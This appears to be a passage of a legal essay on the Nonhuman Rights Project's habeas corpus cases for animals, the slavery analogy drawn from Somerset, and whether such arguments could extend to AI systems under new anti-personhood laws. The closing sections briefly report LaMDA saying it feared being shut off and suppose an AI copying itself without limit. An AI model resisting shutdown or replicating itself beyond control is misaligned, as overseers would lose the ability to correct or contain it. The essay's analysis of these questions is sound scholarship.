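The NhRP could answer that rules about how to keep an animal only assume a right to keep it, and that Mansfield's sentence requires more than an assumption. But nobody in Happy's case doubted that New York law lets people own animals, so the NhRP's argument would depend heavily on this answer. Eisen thinks it more plausible to argue that a particular owner has broken the welfare laws, as petitioners did for an orangutan in Argentina and a bear in Colombia. The NhRP has refused to make that argument. According to the hearing transcript in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Tommy* (2014), Wise told the judges that the chimpanzee's owner was complying with state and federal statutes, and that the statutes were inadequate.

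Wilson replied that judges in habeas cases had asked whether a detention was unjust, even when the captor had a general legal right to detain. His best example is one of Mansfield's own cases. In 1774 a father used habeas corpus to make his wife bring their six-year-old daughter, Anne Bissell, to court. The mother had fled with the child because he mistreated her. Mansfield acknowledged that "the natural right is with the father," then said he would do what seemed best for Anne, and placed her in a school where both parents could visit.

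His other examples are less clear. An English court agreed that a husband had coercive power over his wife, but still freed Lady Rawlinson, whose husband had kidnapped her as she left church. The court freed her because the couple had signed a deed of separation, a legal ground for release that did not require the judges to go beyond the law.

In these cases, judges limited rights that husbands and fathers held under the common law, which judges had made and could change. Overriding a statute goes further, and the judges in the slavery cases did not do that. Somerset was a slave under Virginia's law, but no English statute had made him one. In *Lemmon*, as Wilson himself reported, the trial judge relied partly on a New York statute that freed slaves whom their owners brought into the state. Wilson counted common law as a kind of positive law, which obscures the difference between changing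 judge-made law and overriding a statute.

Rivera went further than he did. She wrote that a legislature may add to an animal's protections but may not limit rights that come from its autonomy. This would answer the objection, but it isn't Mansfield's rule, under which positive law could support even slavery. DiFiore complained that neither dissenter had identified a source for such a right in New York law. The majority had the stronger argument on this point, at least based on Somerset's case.

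Another objection concerned the remedy the NhRP sought, which was to move Happy to a sanctuary. DiFiore took this as an implicit admission that Happy had no right to be at liberty. At Tommy's hearing in Albany in 2014, Justice Karen Peters had asked Wise, if Tommy had a right to his freedom, "why wouldn't he just be released?" Wise answered that northern courts that freed enslaved children placed them with someone who could look after them.

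Past cases give the NhRP more support here. Wilson described a 1724 case in which judges debated whether the writ allowed them only to free ten-year-old Frances Howland. They decided that it allowed more, and moved her to her uncle's custody although she was very unwilling to go. In 2016, an Argentine court granted habeas corpus to a zoo chimpanzee named Cecilia and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. Rivera added that the only reason Happy could not safely walk out into the Bronx was that people had taken her from her herd.

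In Wilson's only example of a transfer between masters, Mansfield explained that when he granted writs for enslaved men whom the navy had forced into service, he meant to return them to their owners, not to free them. The example shows that judges used the writ to move people from one confinement to another, but it also supports Eisen's point that habeas corpus served slaveholders as well as slaves.

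### What the comparison implies about Black people

Two scholars whom Eisen quotes object to how animal advocates use the history of slavery. The legal scholar Angela Harris wrote in 2009 that the analogy often assumes that the African American struggle for rights "is over, and that it was successful." Claire Jean Kim, a political scientist, accused advocates of invoking slavery with the aim of "pronouncing it dead and naming animal slavery as its successor." Eisen agrees, and points to mass incarceration and to the clause in the US Constitution that still permits forced labour as punishment for a crime.

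Kim was criticising a book by other animal-rights authors, but the same complaint could be made about the NhRP's own writing. BioEdge (2026) quotes a passage from the NhRP's website that lists African Americans among groups who "used to be considered legal things" and, after years of struggle, "are now legal persons." The NhRP then describes its own work as a similar struggle. The statement is accurate on Wise's definition of a legal person, but a reader who doesn't know that definition will take it to mean that the earlier struggles ended well.

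Wilson took Harris's criticism seriously and cited her at length. He wrote that racists had long equated Black people with animals to justify enslaving them, and that some animal advocates had since made matters worse. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, for instance, once displayed a photograph of a lynched Black man beside one of a cow at slaughter. Wilson proposed to stop asking whether an animal is a person: "Happy is not a person. Happy is an elephant." He reasoned that legal personhood could not be a condition of using the writ, because judges had granted it to people whom the law treated as chattels.

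This is the most careful answer anyone gave in the case, but accepting it means giving up much of Wise's theory, in which Somerset's story matters because a thing became a person. Wilson also came close to the sort of comparison he had warned against when he claimed that animals today have far greater rights than enslaved people in England or America, "who had none." That claim is too strong for England, as Thomas Lewis's testimony in Mansfield's court shows.

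The NhRP itself replies that it compares legal positions and procedures, not the beings in them. Wise told the Albany judges that he was "in no way comparing Tommy to any human slaves." A few weeks after the decision on Happy, Davis, in *The legal fight to #FreeHappy and the importance of dissent*, endorsed Wilson's warning against equating the suffering of animals with that of enslaved people, and wrote that the NhRP heeds this warning "in all our pleadings and arguments."

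Rivera gave the fullest version of this reply. She wrote that she was pointing only to the historical fact that judges had let people use habeas corpus even when the law refused to recognise their humanity, and was not putting elephants on an equal footing with humans. Her examples included the Ponca leader Standing Bear, who won his release in 1879 although the federal government argued that Native Americans were not "persons" under the law.

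The distinction is sound but hard to maintain. In the same post, Davis praised the dissenters for linking the oppression of human beings to "the suffering and rightlessness of nonhuman animals." Of the two, only rightlessness is a legal status, so once an advocate brings in suffering, the comparison is no longer only about procedure.

Richard Cupp, a law professor who filed a brief in Happy's case, argues that judges who freed slaves were recognising that human beings were human. In his view, the law had been wrong about them, and correcting that mistake gives no reason to include another species. This objection applies however tactfully advocates make the comparison. DiFiore's majority opinion rests on much the same idea. Rivera called it "question begging in its purest form," because the majority never explained why being human should be what matters.

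Rivera was right that the majority had not explained it. But Cupp can accept all her historical examples, since they all concern human beings. Judges in those cases granted the writ to people whom the law ranked as chattels or inferiors, but the cases can't settle whether those people deserved it because they were human or because of some quality that an elephant might share.

To answer Cupp, the NhRP needs its argument from autonomy. Its Pennsylvania petition (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025) quotes a passage arguing that basic liberties belong to all humans, so they must depend on autonomy rather than on species membership or rare talents like Lincoln's political skill. This is a real argument against Cupp, though it goes further than Wise's usual claim that autonomy is sufficient but not necessary. If basic liberties depend on autonomy, a child like Beth, who is in an irreversible coma,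 has a much weaker claim to them.

### Whether the comparison persuades judges

Peters gave the NhRP an early warning about the comparison near the end of Wise's argument for Tommy on 8 October 2014. She suggested that he lobby the legislature instead. Wise replied that Mansfield had told the slaveholders in Somerset's case to go to Parliament, but had still understood that he had a judge's duty to perform. According to the NhRP's transcript, Peters answered, "I keep having a difficult time with your using slavery as an analogy." She advised him to spend his last two minutes on something else. When he assured her that he was not comparing Tommy to a slave, she again told him to move on. He turned to autonomy, but returned to Mansfield in his closing sentences, asking the judges to assume without deciding that Tommy could be a person.

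There is less evidence that the comparison has lost the NhRP a case. Peters's court ruled against Tommy because it held that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. DiFiore gave several other grounds for ruling against Happy, and her opinion would stand without the word "odious." Both judges who voted for Happy relied heavily on the slavery cases, though Fahey wrote a sympathetic opinion in 2018 without relying on Somerset.

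In New York, the NhRP could hardly have avoided the comparison with slavery, because *Lemmon* is one of the state's own precedents and its courts are proud of it. Wilson pointed out that DiFiore herself had recently called the trial judge in that case "courageous" and "heroic" for granting habeas corpus, and that the court system had sent an exhibition about the case on tour. Elsewhere, the NhRP could use the cases about wives and children to make much of the same argument. Anne Bissell's case is closer to what the NhRP wants for an elephant, because Mansfield chose a better place for her instead of simply releasing her. These cases involve less of the racial history, though DiFiore objected to comparisons with them too.

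The Nonhuman Rights Project still uses the dissents, and it noted in its Pennsylvania petition that Wilson had since become New York's Chief Judge. Wilson had argued that the word "person" in New York's habeas statute does not settle whether the writ can extend beyond humans, but in Pennsylvania, McGinley treated the same word as decisive.

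## The case in arguments about rights for AI systems

Few writers on rights for AI systems seem to rely on Somerset's case, and there is no well-known habeas corpus petition for an AI system. Mostly, it is animal rights advocates who make the link. Wise made it in an interview for How We Get To Next's *When Does an Artificial Intelligence Become a Person?*, which appeared the year after Hercules and Leo's hearing. He said that people would reuse the NhRP's arguments for chimpanzees "when, and if, robots ever can attain consciousness," and that AI researchers were contacting him more often.

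A few days before Happy lost her case in 2022, news broke that Google had put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave. He had warned that LaMDA, one of its language models, had become sentient, or able to feel. In *When is an animal — or even an AI — a person?*, Torrella (2022) discussed the two stories together and suggested that freeing an elephant might make concern for artificial minds "a little less foreign."

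Lawyers who argue for AI personhood don't usually start from *Somerset*. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, they tend to rely on the legal standing of corporations or on Christopher Stone's 1972 article proposing rights for trees and rivers. Neither model involves a captive, which may be why these lawyers seldom invoke habeas corpus.

### Slavery in the AI debate

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, because they are useful, and can abolish them. It recognises non-fictional persons, such as human beings, because of what they already are. An AI system that was a non-fictional person would merit the rights that human beings have, including habeas corpus and freedom from slavery. They tentatively conclude that this status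 would suit some future systems with humanlike capabilities, but that the AI systems of 2025 should remain objects in law.

Alexander and colleagues' argument is about keeping the law coherent and does not assume that AI systems can suffer. They use slavery as a warning, because the law treated enslaved people as persons in some respects and objects in others, and the contradictions ended in war. Their view that the law never managed to treat enslaved people consistently as things is closer than Wise's account to what historians have found about England before 1772.

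*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts an American case from 1859 involving an enslaved woman named Amy. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that she was a "person" whom the government could punish for stealing mail, so she had a person's duties even though she was also property and lacked a person's rights.

According to Liebman, the practical argument for AI personhood is that courts could hold a system directly liable when its decisions are too opaque or independent to blame on its maker. Tommy lost because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, but an AI system might become a legal person by bearing duties without having any rights. Such personhood would not free the system from anyone's control. The NhRP's own lawyers define a legal person differently. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, defines it as an entity with at least one right or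 one duty, so an AI system with only duties would qualify. It might not qualify under Wise's definition, which requires the capacity for a right.

Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale, whom Liebman quotes, oppose robot rights, calling them "a smoke screen" for the harm that AI does to people. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two co-authors warned in 2017 that powerful people could exploit legal personhood for machines. Alexander and colleagues cite Bryson's earlier chapter, "Robots Should Be Slaves," as a dissent from the view that AI leaves a gap in legal responsibility.

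The objections that Harris and Kim raised against animal advocates would be stronger against advocates of AI rights. Few people doubt that elephants can suffer, but it is an open question whether any AI system can. Comparing an AI system with an enslaved person therefore risks making a known atrocity look speculative.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a critical paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) argues that the American tradition reserved personhood rights for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. But he worries about how law develops by analogy, and he thinks current trends point toward some kind of personhood for AI. If he is right, a court victory for an elephant could help an AI system even if the elephant's lawyers never mentioned AI.

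### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

In 2022 Idaho became the first state to deny personhood to animals and AI in the same law. It provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" shall not have personhood in the state. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had brought the issue to her. She also told colleagues about a planned Texas brothel whose robots would supposedly have had workers' rights. According to Liebman, Nichols's first draft covered "animals," which would have included people, and left the status of corporations in doubt. Nichols corrected both problems within a week.

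Utah followed in 2024. Under its law, public bodies, including the courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven kinds of entity, among them artificial intelligence, weather and nonhuman animals. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, cited Happy's case as an example of what he wanted to prevent. The NhRP had lost that case, but the case helped to produce a law that denies personhood to AI systems as well as elephants.

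Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), counts nine states that have passed or considered such laws. He lists North Dakota as having passed one, but Liebman explains that legislators there dropped the ban and enacted only a general definition of "person."

The Ohio bill goes further than Idaho's or Utah's because it also makes a claim about science. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient," bar them from legal personhood, and forbid anyone to consider them to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings." When someone asked the sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, he answered "imago dei," the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image. The bill has gotten no further than a House committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives'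 *House Bill 469* page. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI.

Other states have bills about AI alone:

- **Oklahoma:** The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would," as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. Most of the state's AI bills had stalled by June, according to Eger (2026), in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order*.
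- **Tennessee:** Both houses passed a bill in April 2026 that excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person." AI Law Wiki (2026) listed it as awaiting the governor's signature later that month.
- **Kentucky:** In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a law under which AI could not be a person or a shield from criminal liability, as James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported.

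In Idaho and Utah combined, Republicans voted 162–5 for the laws and Democrats 34–3 against them. The bills about AI alone seem to have broader support, probably because their sponsors talk about stopping companies from blaming their software for accidents. Rost accepts that aim but objects that none of the bills expires or provides for a scientific review. He suggests Oklahoma could have required its legislature to renew the ban after ten years.

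The NhRP challenged Utah's law in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the legislature took over the courts' power to develop the common law and bound later legislatures. It mentions, as one reason the law might need to change, that artificial general intelligence may be "only decades away, if that." This passing remark may be the closest the NhRP has come to litigating about AI. The trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide, and it did not rule on whether the law was valid. Rost described the case as still pending in June 2026.

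### Whether these laws are Mansfield's positive law

Mansfield looked for a law that allowed or approved what Stewart had done to Somerset. The Idaho and Utah laws deny AI systems legal personhood, but they do not authorise anyone to hold, sell or delete them. A closer equivalent in 1772 would have been an Act of Parliament declaring that no African could be a legal person in England, without addressing what a master was allowed to do.

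Such an Act would have made Mansfield's question pointless. A Utah judge who finds no law authorising an AI system's captivity still cannot recognise its right to be free, because Utah's statute defines legal personhood as legal rights and obligations. The judge could perhaps order the owner to respond, on the NhRP's theory that a judge who does so only assumes personhood for the sake of argument, but could not then rule for the system. Idaho's law doesn't define personhood, which leaves slightly more room for Judge Wilson's approach of extending the writ to a captive without calling it a person.

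In states without such laws, an AI system would still have a weaker case than Somerset. Mansfield required positive law for slavery because he thought it odious, and he never suggested that owning a ship or a plough needed the same support. The lack of a statute could matter only if a judge first accepted that owning an AI system resembles owning a human being.

Somerset's case also gives little help in attacking the statutes. The NhRP told the Utah court that the legislature lacks "unbridled power" to take away common law rights. Under Mansfield's rule, by contrast, Parliament could have authorised even slavery. The NhRP's argument therefore depends on Utah's constitution.

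### The Somerset model applied to an AI system

Wise did not explain in his remark about robots how the NhRP's method would work for one, so this has to be inferred from the animal cases.

A writ of habeas corpus requires a prisoner and a place of detention. Somerset was one man held on one ship, but a company can run copies of the same AI model on many machines in several states. The captive might be the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine how it behaves), a single running copy, or an agent that keeps its own memory over time. Alexander and colleagues limit their proposal to "suitably advanced, individuated" systems and acknowledge that it is unsettled which systems or copies would qualify. Until this is settled, a judge could not say whose detention the owner had to justify.

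Custody is a further problem. In Happy's case, DiFiore remarked that corporations are persons for some purposes but have no liberty for habeas corpus to protect, because they "cannot be held in custody." She was rejecting a comparison between corporations and animals and did not discuss AI, but her remark weakens the case for reaching habeas corpus through corporate personhood. A corporation that the law set up around an AI system could own property and bring lawsuits, but it could not be held in custody, so a court could not order its release.

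The petitioner would have to argue that the system itself is the captive. This argument has some basis, since an AI system runs on physical machines, and whoever controls them can cut it off from the outside world, pause it or erase it. But the NhRP has always claimed a right to *bodily* liberty. If custody means restraining a body, the argument might work for a robot but not for a chatbot.

Finding a petitioner would be easier, at least under Jaffe's reading of New York's statute. Lemoine, for example, would not have needed to show any special relationship with LaMDA. An AI system might also request the writ on its own behalf, which no chimpanzee can do, but a judge would have trouble interpreting the request. LaMDA told Lemoine it feared being turned off, but the expert consensus was that it was not sentient. Developers can train a model to ask for freedom or to say it is content, and two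 copies of the same model may give opposite answers.

An AI system that could suffer might be unable to tell anyone. Max Daniel of the think tank Sentience Politics told How We Get To Next that the first digital minds may be closer to animals than to humans, a concern he took from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Someone else would then have to petition on the system's behalf, but would have little evidence to show the court.

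The hardest step is the evidence. AI agents that plan and pursue goals with little human oversight arguably already meet the NhRP's definition of autonomy. Relying on autonomy alone hardly matters for elephants, because everyone in Happy's case accepted that they also have emotions. But AI systems may be autonomous without feeling anything, and a test based only on autonomy could give a right to liberty to something that has no interest in being free. Torrella's worry that the NhRP's approach ties protection to intelligence is more serious for AI systems than for animals.

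The usual kinds of proof are also weaker for AI systems. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing about grief, so it may express grief by imitating that writing, which a chimpanzee mourning a companion cannot be doing. In April 2026, a team at the AI company Anthropic reported finding emotion-like representations inside its model that influence the model's behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. In a survey of 582 AI researchers that Rost cites in The Regulatory Review, the median respondent put the chance of AI having any kind of inner experience within ten years at 25 to 30 percent.

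Eisen's proposed test for animals, which requires proof that the captive feels the burdens of captivity, would suit AI systems better than the NhRP's test. It would also be much harder to pass, and a petition for an AI system would probably fail it on current evidence.

Even if a petition succeeded, the judge would still have to decide what to order. An AI system cannot leave its hardware and walk away as Somerset could. The owner could publish the weights, but then anyone could copy and alter the system, so publication would not clearly free it. A court could forbid the owner to erase or retrain the system, but it would stay where it was. The closest equivalent to an elephant sanctuary would be a trustee who took over the system and kept it running. DiFiore's majority refused to use habeas corpus to move Happy from one confinement to another, so a New York judge would probably refuse this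 transfer too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out another difficulty in the same magazine article as Wise. A simulated human might want to copy itself, and if nobody could stop it, the copies could in theory use up all available resources. Judge Wilson would have had courts weigh the value of keeping an animal confined against that of releasing it. Under that test, a company holding a powerful AI system could argue that its control protects the public, and a judge would need strong evidence to reject that argument.
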